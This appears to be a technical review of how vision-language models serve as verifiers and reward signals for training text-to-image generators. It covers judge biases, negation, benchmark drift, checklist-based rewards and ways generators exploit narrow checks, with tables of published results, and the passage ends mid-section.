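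Some current VLMs, like the older BLIP-2, say "yes" too readily. For *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 600 generated images by answering one question for every object in the prompt and one for every attribute or relation. They put the same questions to eight VLMs and to their own program, which uses a detector to find the objects, other models to outline them and estimate their depth, and a classifier to name their colour and material. The table covers the requirements for something to be present or true. People judged about 83% of these to be met, so a program that always answers "yes" would be right about 83% of the time.

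| Judge | Accuracy | Met requirements recognised | Unmet requirements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91% | 97% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 96% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79% | 76% | 94% |
| Detector-based program | 91% | 96% | 66% |

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B differ by only two points in accuracy, but the first wrongly accepts 39% of unmet requirements and the second 19%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less accurate than always answering "yes", yet it may be a usable training signal. If the reward is the mean of hard yes-or-no answers, the amount that meeting a requirement adds to the expected reward depends on how much more often the judge answers "yes" when the requirement is met than when it is not. That difference is 70 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 72 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 58 for InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would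 be a poor choice if every answer had to be "yes", because it would reject most correct images with eight requirements.

These rates are also worse than those in the earlier example of how errors add up, which assumed that the VLM wrongly answers "yes" for 10% of unmet requirements. Qwen3-VL-8B does so for 24%. If its errors were independent, an image with one defect would pass all eight questions 18% of the time instead of 7%. If one image in ten were correct and each of the others had one defect, about 69% of the images that pass would be defective.

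People rejected 66% of the 600 images, so a verifier that always answered "no" would agree with their whole-image verdicts 66% of the time. InternVL3-8B, asked in a single question whether the image matched the full prompt, agreed with people on only 57% of the images. An older model, mPLUG, agreed on 69% when it answered part by part, but it reached that figure by passing only 9% of the images.

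### Accuracy on each skill

Averaging a verifier's results over skills can hide a skill it cannot judge. The human labels that Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected for *GenEval 2* can expose this. The benchmark has 800 templated prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. People marked each atom as right or wrong instead of giving one verdict per image.

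The benchmark's automatic scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM one question per atom and records the probability the VLM gives the right answer. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so the scorer cannot omit or invent a requirement. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are right, and the geometric mean scores the whole prompt. In one picture with the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows, the VLM gave each of the two requested numbers a probability below one in a million and each of the other five answers a probability of 0.99. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

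Soft-TIFA's scores, averaged over four recent generators, followed the same pattern as people's for objects, attributes, counts and positions, but not for verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over". The generators scored 65.0% on verbs when people judged the images and 31.4% when the VLM did. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this gap, and training could then push the generator away from pictures of a chase that people accept.

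Counting appears easy to judge in Kamath and colleagues' study and hard in others. Bhatnagar found that automatic judges failed at six and seven objects, and Hu, Bell and Zheng avoided direct questions about numbers because VLMs often got them wrong. Three differences in method may explain the disagreement. Kamath and colleagues compared average scores, in which images that the judge wrongly passes can offset images that it wrongly fails. Most of their numbers, which run from two to seven, are within the range Bhatnagar found reliable. They also ask "How many bicycles are in the image?", which doesn't mention the requested number, so a VLM inclined to say "yes" can't just agree with it. A developer should therefore test counting image by image, separately for each number, with the wording planned for training.

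Elfatairy and colleagues break down the results for attributes and relations. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each judge's score for an image and the share of the image's requirements that people considered met. The last column compares one person with the majority of the other two.

| Type of prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | Detector-based program | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
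| Colour | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Bigger, smaller, taller, shorter | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Left, right, above, below | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| In front of, behind | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Near, far | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

With 100 images per row, the typical 95% interval is 26 points wide, so most of the gaps between judges could be due to chance. The detector-based program also has an advantage because its developers set its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images. The results still suggest that a developer might use a VLM to check the colour of the cup and a program to check relative size. People also agree less about depth and distance than about colour, which limits how well any verifier can score on depth and distance.

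A verifier can score higher than a human annotator without being better at judging images. On pass/fail verdicts for whole images, the program had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with the majority of three annotators, while a single annotator had 0.66 with the majority of the other two. This comparison favours the program because two annotators can disagree, which makes their majority a noisier standard than a majority of three.

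### Requirements that forbid something

Elfatairy and colleagues used images generated from prompts with up to two negative requirements, such as "a non-wooden bench". A generator cannot satisfy this requirement by leaving out the bench. The annotators answered "Is the bench wooden?", for which the right answer is "no". The VLMs answered each such question both in this positive form and with the negation included, as in "Is the bench non-wooden?"

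The table gives Cohen's kappa with people's majority answers, for single requirements.

| Judge | Positive requirement | Negative requirement, asked positively | Negative requirement, asked with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Detector-based program | 0.64 | 0.56 | not applicable |
| One person | 0.73 | 0.60 | not applicable |

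Agreement drops from the first column to the second for both people and VLMs. Negation may not be the cause, because the first column includes many easy checks that an object is present, while the second has only attributes and relations. But only the wording changes between the second and third columns, and every VLM does worse in the third.

Qwen3-VL-8B answers "yes" too often, whether the question about a forbidden property is positive ("Is the bench wooden?") or negated ("Is the bench non-wooden?"). When the property was in the picture, the model answered the positive question correctly 84% of the time and the negated one only 36% of the time. When the property was absent, it was right 71% of the time on the positive question and 91% on the negated one. A wrong "yes" to the positive question fails a good image, while a wrong "yes" to the negated question passes a bad one. A judge that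 handled negation correctly would give opposite answers to the two questions, but Qwen3-VL-8B did so for only 62% of the negative requirements and Qwen3-VL-32B for 78%.

This is a reason to doubt the rewording that Huang and colleagues use in AlphaGRPO, which asks "Is the vial not glowing?" so that "yes" stays the right answer. Asking "Is the vial glowing?" and rewarding the probability of "no" would probably be more accurate. DEPICT achieves the same effect by comparing the answer with the one from the caption, so nobody has to mark the expected answer. But the direction of the error varies between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to answer "no" to both forms, so with the negated question it passed few bad images but rejected most good ones.

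The same experiment provides evidence on whether splitting a judgment makes a weak verifier more reliable. The next table gives the kappa for complete images, where an image passes only if it meets every requirement.

| Judge | One question with the whole prompt | Separate questions, negations kept | Separate questions, all positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
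| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each VLM judged the same images much better when asked several short questions than when asked one long one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, splitting the question added 0.06 and rewording the parts to remove negation added another 0.16, so most of the gain came from the rewording. The single question may do worse partly because an answer counts as "yes" only when its probability exceeds one half, and a different threshold might suit a long prompt better. But Qwen3-VL-8B also ranked images better with the split questions, with a τ of 0.61 against 0.46, and ranking needs no threshold. The gain could be smaller for ordinary prompts, which contain little negation.

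### Retesting when the generator changes

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval's detector against people in 2023, and it did well. To see whether that still held, Kamath and colleagues generated images for all 553 GenEval prompts with eight generators released over about three years. They repeated this with longer, rewritten prompts for the six generators trained to use them. Three people judged every image, giving 23,226 judgments. The table compares the share of images that passed for six of the generators on the original prompts.

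| Generator | GenEval's detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap grew from about 2 or 3 points for the oldest generators to 17.7 for the newest, which ranked first with people and third with the detector. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it missed a table that BAGEL had drawn differently. It also labelled a toothbrush, correctly drawn above a bus, as a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms or people's hands.

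Drift like this can also distort a training result. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Liu and colleagues trained on a GenEval reward, was not audited. If the detector scores its images too low by about as much as it does the Large version's, some of the rise in its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 came from images people would already have accepted before training, and the generator learned partly to draw objects as they appear in COCO. With rewritten prompts, people passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from Flux.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so GenEval has little room left to measure progress.

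The prompts in GenEval 2 are much harder. People judged 85.3% of the atoms correct for the best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, but judged only 35.8% of its images correct in every atom. Human labels for half of the benchmark's prompts can be used to test the automatic scorers. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

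| VLM answering the questions | VQAScore | TIFA-style hard answers | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 0.924 | 0.916 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o | 0.912 | 0.866 | 0.906 |

Soft-TIFA beats VQAScore with all three Qwen models but not with GPT-4o. Most of its advantage with Qwen3-VL comes from images made with rewritten prompts, where it leads by 0.944 to 0.905. With the original prompts, which are closest to ordinary use, it leads by only 0.942 to 0.935, a much smaller difference than the gains from splitting in the experiment with negation.

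These high values are also partly due to the mix of prompts. People accepted 43% of the images for prompts with three atoms and 1% for prompts with ten. Given the acceptance rates that Kamath and colleagues report, a program that never saw an image and gave shorter prompts higher scores would reach an AUROC of about 0.79 on the original prompts. The link between question counts and scores matters here, because such a program would do no better than chance among images of one prompt. An AUROC of 0.94 over mixed prompts may therefore overstate how well Soft-TIFA would rank a training group.

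The comparison across years favours splitting prompts into questions more clearly. With each Qwen model used as its VLM, VQAScore was less accurate on generators released after that model, while Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy. Kamath and colleagues suggest that short questions make the VLM less sensitive to changes in image style, though they warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean also does not estimate the share of correct images. It was 0.446 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people found only 31.0% of the images correct.

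Running a second judge is an easy way to catch some problems between human tests. *GenEval 2* recommends Qwen3-VL for its questions, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results from the 8-billion-parameter version alongside those from InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. If their results begin to diverge, at least one judge has become less reliable. But both may be making the same mistake, so agreement between them does not replace testing against people.

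### How many human labels are enough

The way people are asked to judge images affects the result. Wiles and colleagues had people judge the same images in four ways: marking each word of the prompt, rating the overall fit, answering the scene graph's questions, and comparing two images side by side. On prompts from existing datasets, annotators' agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.66 and 0.82 for words, 0.57 and 0.72 for questions, and 0.36 and 0.78 for overall ratings. For side-by-side comparisons, agreement fell below 0.5 for half of the pairs of generators tested. The ranking of two generators by average score could also reverse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Imagen by 0.86 to 0.74 when people marked words, but lost by 0.76 to 0.84 when they answered questions.

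A developer who plans to train on atomic questions should therefore have people answer those same questions, one image at a time. People will still disagree on some prompts, because these require special knowledge or depend on taste. When Wiles and colleagues kept only prompts on which annotators mostly agreed, 531 of about 1,000 remained in one set and 725 of about 1,000 in the other. Removing the disputed prompts makes the test less noisy, but the test then doesn't measure how well the verifier handles them, so they should be left out of training too.

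The smallest useful test can consist of matched pairs of images. For each skill, the developer finds two images that the generator to be trained made from the same prompt, one that meets the requirement and one that doesn't. For the running prompt, these could be a picture with three apples and one with four. The verifier scores both images on that requirement. It succeeds if it scores the correct image higher, and a tie counts as half a success. A program that always prints "yes" ties on every pair and so scores 50%, as does one that scores images by the length of the prompt.

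About 70 pairs per skill, each from a different prompt, would be enough to detect serious problems. If the verifier ranks 50 of the 70 correctly, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 60% to 81%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance. The same images can be used to estimate how often it answers "yes" when a requirement is unmet, to within about 10 points if the rate is near 24%, as it is for Qwen3-VL-8B. Testing five skills (presence, number, colour, position and lettering) takes 350 pairs, or 2,100 answers if three people label each image. That is about a quarter of the number of answers Elfatairy and colleagues collected. Prompts with negation would add a sixth skill.

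If the generator meets a requirement 70% of the time, someone has to look at 3.8 images of a prompt on average to find a pair of one success and one failure. At 90% it takes about ten images, and at 99% about 100. A skill with a 99% success rate leaves little to train, so the developer can skip the pairs and check only that the verifier doesn't reject good images. Prompts that easily yield both successes and failures are also the most useful for group-relative training.

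If the lower end of the interval is close to 50% for a skill, the developer should try another tool or wording for it, or leave it out of the reward. Training can start after a good result, but it may still go wrong, because it pushes the generator toward images that the verifier overrates, and a random sample may contain few of them. The result also applies only to the generator that made the pairs, so the developer needs to test the verifier on new pairs from a partly trained version before relying on it for the rest of the run.

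## Building a training reward from many checks

Once a developer knows which checks agree with people, they can train a generator on the results. DreamSync (2023) did this without reinforcement learning. The generator drew several images for each prompt, VQA models checked them, and DreamSync fine-tuned the generator on the images that passed. It then repeated the cycle with the improved generator. The generator learns nothing from images that fail, so a prompt whose images all fail contributes nothing to training.

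RubricRL (November 2025) brought prompt-specific criteria into reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a language model writes about ten yes/no criteria covering how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks. The reward is the share of these criteria that the image meets. An image that meets six criteria therefore gets a higher reward than one that meets four, even if neither would have passed DreamSync's filter.

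Ban and colleagues compared filtering with reinforcement learning, using the same 10,000 prompts and the same two scores, a checklist and PickScore. Filtering sampled eight images per prompt and kept at most one, over three rounds. On the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark's questions, filtering raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's share of "yes" answers from 0.328 to 0.351, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.405. For Flux.1-dev, the share rose from 0.446 to 0.492 with filtering and 0.529 with reinforcement learning. People preferred the reinforcement-learning version of Stable Diffusion to the filtered one in 64.9% of comparisons.

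### One judge, two ways of asking

A checklist may beat a whole-image score simply because a better model answers the questions. Huang and colleagues ruled this out by using one VLM for both, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had given their two pictures of the bench the same mark. Their reward uses two lists of questions for each prompt, one about what the prompt asks for and one about the quality of the rendering. The VLM's score for each question is the rescaled probability of "yes". The program averages the scores in each list and combines the two averages:

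r = √(v_sem · v_qua)

Here v_sem is the average score for the prompt's requirements and v_qua is the average for quality. The formula is a geometric mean, but a failed requirement is first averaged with the rest of its list, which softens the penalty. An image for the running prompt that scores 0.95 on seven requirements and 0.10 on the lettering, with a quality average of 0.90, gets a reward of 0.871. It would get 0.925 if the lettering also scored 0.95. A correct image with a quality average of 0.80 would get 0.872, so this reward penalizes a misspelt sign about as much as slightly poorer rendering.

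The table compares generators after training with different rewards. VIEScore is the whole-image score from the same VLM.

| Generator and reward | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untrained | 74.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| PickScore | 77.6 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
| VIEScore | 76.2 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| Question lists | 79.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
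| BAGEL, untrained | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| VIEScore | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Question lists | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

The question lists did better than VIEScore in five of the six comparisons and practically tied on BAGEL's short prompts. Training BAGEL on VIEScore lowered its GenEval score.

Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for these scores, but another of their experiments suggests how much they can vary. Adding a very small penalty for moving away from the original model lowered BAGEL's GenEval score from 85.0 to 84.1 and its score on long prompts from 79.5 to 78.7. Differences of about a point may therefore come from chance or a minor setting. BAGEL's gain of 1.1 points over the untrained model is about that size, while the lists' lead over VIEScore on GenEval is larger, at 3.1 points for one generator and 3.4 for the other.

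In this comparison, the question lists have another advantage besides splitting the judgment into parts. A language model writes out each prompt's requirements in advance, and it may be much more capable than the VLM that judges the images. (Huang and colleagues used the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write the training prompts and may have used it for the questions too.) A stricter test would give the VLM the same list of requirements and ask for a single mark. If that mark worked as well as the separate answers, the benefit would come from spelling out the requirements.

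The test with the bench combined the effects of narrower questions and of probabilities. Training BAGEL on hard answers to the same questions helps separate them. BAGEL's GenEval score was 81.7 with VIEScore, 84.0 with hard answers and 85.1 with probabilities, so about two thirds of the gain came from asking separate questions. Probabilities seem to matter less here than they did on Winoground, perhaps because a long list of hard answers already gives a fairly fine-grained score.

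At the higher of two image resolutions, training BAGEL on the prompt's requirements alone left its score on short TIIF prompts almost unchanged, at 76.3 compared with 76.4 before training. Adding the quality questions raised it to 78.7. This gain is surprising because TIIF tests instruction following, but cleaner images may make it easier for the benchmark's judge to recognise what they show.

On 200 prompts from real users, human raters judged the trained BAGEL better than the untrained one at following the prompt 36.5% of the time and worse 25.5% of the time. They did not compare it with the version trained on VIEScore, so the evidence here for splitting comes entirely from automatic benchmarks.

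### Partial credit and pass/fail verdicts

*OmniVerifier-C1* offers a mathematical argument for rewarding the share of requirements that an image meets. Suppose a prompt splits into K requirements with nothing lost, and the verifier answers every question correctly. Take two random images of the prompt that meet different numbers of requirements. The share always puts them in the right order. A pass/fail verdict does so only when exactly one of the two is perfect, which happens with probability

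2q_K(1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²)

where q_k is the proportion of images that meet exactly k requirements and the sum runs from k = 0 to K. For the running prompt, suppose 10% of images meet all eight requirements and 30% each meet seven, six and five. The verdict then orders only a quarter of such pairs correctly and ties the rest. If no image is perfect, it ties them all.

The proof defines quality as the number of requirements met, so a reward equal to that number is guaranteed to be best when every answer is correct. Real answers contain errors, so the reward can give two images of different quality the same score or rank them in the wrong order. A score from 0 to 10 for the whole image also gives partial credit, and the proof does not cover it. The proof is therefore a good reason to avoid pass/fail rewards, but it does not show that the judgment has to be split into separate checks.

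The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. One gives a true-or-false verdict, and the other writes its own questions, answers them and outputs the share of "yes" answers. They trained generators using each version as the reward, and also tried UnifiedReward, which scores the image as a whole. The table gives the resulting GenEval scores.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image-2512 |
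|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Pass/fail verdict | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.73 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Share of questions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

UnifiedReward, which does not split the check into separate questions, beat the pass/fail verdict by about half as much as the question list did. This suggests that partial credit explains much of the question list's lead, though the comparison is rough because UnifiedReward is a different model with different training.

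Training also improved the verifier in this experiment on small questions, raising its accuracy from 67.0% to 94.0% on 200 new questions labelled by people. Each image in its training data gave it one exercise in predicting the overall score and one in answering each question. Elfatairy and colleagues measured 93% for the original model on their own questions, so these 200 were probably harder or had a more even mix of right answers. It is unclear how well the generators would have done if the original VLM had answered the questions.

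The trained verifier's overall scores were most accurate when it was told to write 11 to 20 questions. On 200 samples, they differed from the reference scores by an average of 0.039, compared with 0.083 for at most 10 questions and 0.072 for 21 to 30. The longest lists contained repeats and irrelevant questions, such as whether an apple is a fruit. Huang and colleagues had found that merging questions into at most ten hurt training, and this result suggests that the useful number of questions also has an upper limit.

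When a task has a single correct image, a verifier can check an attempt more reliably by comparing it with the solution. *OmniVerifier-C1* also trains an image editor to solve mazes and small Sudoku grids. The editor scored 85.3 on mazes when the verifier had the solution, compared with 67.8 when the verifier had to work out the answer itself. For Sudoku, the scores were 90.0 and 77.7. Ordinary requests, such as a prompt for three apples, have many correct images, so this method does not apply to them.

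### How to structure the list

For Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues tested which features of a checklist matter in training. Their full method used prompt-specific questions with a dependency graph, plus PickScore as a separate reward for looks. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward and with several variants. Gemini 3 Flash then compared each variant's images with those of the full method on 1,000 new prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

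| Change to the reward | Win rate against the full method |
|---|---|
| Ignore the dependency graph | 45.8% |
| Use the same 15 general questions for every prompt | 46.6% |
| Replace PickScore with questions about aesthetics | 48.3% |

With 1,000 prompts, a model equal to the full method could easily score between 47% and 53%. The first two losses are therefore just large enough to take seriously, while the third could be due to chance. Ban and colleagues conclude that a checklist is less effective for aesthetics than a learned preference reward. A stronger reason to prefer PickScore is that the aesthetic questions required about ten times as much computation.

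Ignoring the graph was the most harmful. Without it, the penalty for leaving out the blue cup in the running prompt can shrink from three points to one, depending on how the VLM answers questions about the missing cup. In another comparison, a list of faithfulness and aesthetic questions with a graph beat a RubricRL-style list without one by 54% to 46%. The first list was also about three times as long, so the graph may not explain the whole difference.

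The variant with 15 general questions bears on whether splitting the prompt helps at all. To answer questions such as whether the key objects are present or whether the image follows the prompt overall, the VLM has to compare the picture with the entire prompt, much as a whole-image judge does. Prompt-specific questions beat these general ones by only 53.4% to 46.6%. The gap might have been larger if Gemini had judged faithfulness alone, because its instructions also covered image quality.

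### Adding a reward for looks

A learned preference reward such as PickScore comes from people's choices between pairs of images. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer image A to image B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the scores that the reward model gives the images. Such scores reflect overall appeal and can easily miss a wrong count. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, another reward of this type, the HPSv3 score rose by 33% and the checklist score fell by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but raised neither HPSv3 nor PickScore.

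The obvious remedy is to add the two rewards together, but their scales differ. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and checklist scores a standard deviation of 0.15. Failing one question in eight lowers the checklist score by 0.125. In a plain sum, that is worth only a sixteenth of a standard deviation of preference, so training would nearly ignore it. The solution is to normalise each reward before adding them:

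z = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward. The failed question now costs 0.83, and a standard deviation of preference is worth 1.

For Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues computed μ and σ from the images of a single prompt, which can produce the illusory advantages that Wang and colleagues described. Ban and colleagues' October 2026 recipe computes both from the whole batch of 48 prompts with 24 images each. The final step still subtracts each prompt's average reward but divides by the standard deviation of the batch, so a prompt whose images score nearly the same produces only a weak training signal.

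In a direct test on the earlier project, normalising beat a fixed weighted sum by only 51.3% to 48.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. The main advantage of normalising may be convenience, because the later recipe gives every reward a weight of 1 and needs no tuning.

Combining the rewards helped more clearly. Training Flux.1-dev on both the checklist and PickScore raised its checklist score by 10.5% and its PickScore by 3.5%, while training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by only 6.8%. People preferred Stable Diffusion trained on both rewards to the version trained on PickScore alone in 56.2% of comparisons. With about 300 votes, the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 62%, so adding the checklist probably made an improvement that people could see, but the effect may be small.

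### Switching rewards on and off

The October recipe also rewards the answers to the absence questions, but only for strict prompts. It does this with a gate, g, which is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. The total reward is

R = z̄_pref + z_faith + g · z_constr

where z_faith comes from the presence questions, z_constr from the absence questions, and z̄_pref from the preference reward after a possible veto. When Ban and colleagues left the gate open for every prompt, the trained generator removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving only a flat white field.

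The veto responds to exploits, such as garbled lettering that raises the preference score. A VLM checks each image for known exploits, and v is 1 if it finds one and 0 if it does not. The program then computes

z̄_pref = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0)

If an image has garbled lettering, the veto reduces a normalised preference score of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. A clean image keeps its score. Each detector has its own gate, so the one that penalises excessive photorealism is off when the prompt is for a photograph.

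The alternative is to treat the detector's answer as one more reward. Suppose it finds garbled lettering in 10% of images. If the program normalises this reward like the others, a clean image gains 0.33 and a garbled one loses 3, which would outweigh almost any difference in faithfulness. Ban and colleagues instead object that the generator could then earn reward just by satisfying the detector. When they used two preference models to compare each version with the original generator, the veto version won 63.5% and 57.1% of comparisons, while the added-reward version won 52.6% and 41.9%.

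The veto still helps clean images indirectly, because training compares images generated from the same prompt. Lowering one image's reward lowers the group's average, which raises the advantage of the others. But the shift cannot exceed the preference reward that the veto removed.

The formula also leaves a gap because z_pref is positive only when an image scores above the average for the whole batch. If all the images for one prompt score below that average, a garbled image can be the best-scoring one in its group without the veto lowering its reward.

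### What people preferred

Ban and colleagues tested the recipe on Arena, a public website where users vote between two images without knowing which generators made them. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings.

| Generator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On the usual rating scale, FLUX.2-dev's gain of 69 points means people would prefer the trained version about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4's gain of about 20 points corresponds to 53%. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the gains are between about 50 and 88 points for FLUX.2-dev and between about 6 and 33 for Ideogram-4.

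These votes compare the complete recipe with no training, so they do not show how much the checklists contributed. The evidence on that comes from using Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare different versions of FLUX.2-dev with the original on 1,000 prompts. Ban and colleagues used either PickScore or their own preference model, trained on about five million Arena votes.

| Rewards used in training | Win rate with the Arena preference model | Win rate with PickScore |
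|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and presence questions | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, plus absence questions for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, with absence questions for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The presence questions added 8 points with one preference model and 12 with the other. Gated absence questions added another 5 points with the Arena model but almost nothing with PickScore. Ban and colleagues report gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points from this step in their text, which does not match their table. The presence questions are not enough by themselves, since a generator trained only on them won just 36.6% of comparisons with the original.

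On Ideogram-4, the checks seem to have helped mainly by preventing training from damaging the generator. Training on the Arena preference model alone produced a generator that won 26.6% of comparisons with the original. Adding presence questions raised this to 40.1%, and adding gated absence questions raised it to 55.3%. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the win rates were 28.5%, 57.9% and 62.3%. The checks helped under both judges, but presence questions without absence questions were enough to beat the original only under GPT-5.4.

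All these percentages come from one training run per version. Ban and colleagues also saved each model at five points during training and reported the saved copy that did best on the same 1,000 prompts, which could inflate a win rate by a point or two.

The human votes also provide little evidence about the veto's effect. The last row of the table is a version of FLUX.2-dev made by averaging the weights of two trained models, one with the veto and one without. It scored 1202, and the model without the veto scored 1190, a difference well within the margins. Nobody voted on the model with the veto by itself. Ideogram-4 was trained without a veto, and with an additional OCR reward because earlier training had damaged its lettering.

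### The cost of many answers

A checklist multiplies the number of judgments that training needs. In AlphaGRPO, Huang and colleagues generated 448 images at every step, 14 for each of 32 prompts. With 20 questions per prompt, that would be almost 9,000 answers per step and 3.4 million over the run's 380 steps. But each answer takes little compute, because the VLM processes the image once and reuses the result for every question. A further question only requires reading about 20 tokens and writing one.

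Huang and colleagues trained on 64 GPUs and used one in every eight for the verifier. At first, the other GPUs spent 40.8 seconds waiting for rewards. Running a copy of the verifier on each machine cut the wait to 7.3 seconds, and scoring one set of images while the generator produced the next removed nearly all of the remaining wait.

A developer can also send all the questions about an image in one request. Ban and colleagues tested this for Arena-T2I Hard on 100 images with 1,810 questions that a person had answered. Sending the questions together gave the same answers as sending them separately 93.8% of the time, and was slightly more accurate with every VLM family they tried. The benefit of splitting a prompt into questions may therefore come from making the VLM give an answer for each requirement, even when the questions are sent together.

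The choice of VLM made a much larger difference. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 70% of the questions. Qwen3.5-27B, which Ban and colleagues chose for training, reached 91.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 93.0%. Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 99% of the requirements that were met but caught only 49% of those that were not. Elfatairy and colleagues had found that the same model caught 81%. The two tests used different images and prompts. Their instructions also differed, because Ban and colleagues showed the VLM the original prompt along with the questions, which may have made it more likely to say that a requirement was met. Developers should therefore test a verifier with the exact instructions it will receive in training.

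## How generators exploit narrow checks

Training a generator on a check that only counts apples can change every other property of its pictures. Group-relative training usually computes one advantage from the finished image and applies it to every denoising step. Savani, Kveton and colleagues explain in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) that early steps settle the composition and late steps the texture and detail. An image with the right count therefore also reinforces the steps that produced its background and lighting. If most of the passing images happen to have empty backgrounds, empty backgrounds become more common. Any property that tends to accompany high scores and that no check penalises is enough for an exploit.

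### Distorted objects

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both generates and interprets images, on several rewards separately, for about 3,000 steps each. The rewards included HPS, a score trained on human preferences; a score from the detector Grounding DINO; and a score from ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether a whole image matches its prompt. They also trained the model on HPS and the detector combined. During training, they scored the images with other measures to see what else changed.

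Training on a single reward raised that reward while other measures fell. Training on the detector or ORM lowered the scores for aesthetics and human preference, and the pictures became simple scenes built around the requested objects. Training on HPS oversaturated the colours and lowered the scores for getting the objects right, and the run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. VQAScore, which Hong and colleagues monitored but did not train on, did not rise consistently under any reward.

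Every version also drew distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The scores on the 202 pairs of clean and defective images help explain why. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, and the detector tied about as often. When they did not tie, both ranked the clean image higher about three times in four. HPS never tied, but it ranked the clean image higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the detector gave both images 0.9, while ORM and HPS scored the defective one higher.

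Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the rescaled probability of "no" as an extra reward. A program tuned the prompt on about 200 labelled images. It collected the errors each wording produced, had a language model propose revisions, and kept the best. The final prompt includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and lower in 39, though these figures overstate its accuracy if the tuning images came from the same pairs.

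The table shows how realistic GPT-4o found the images of two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge.

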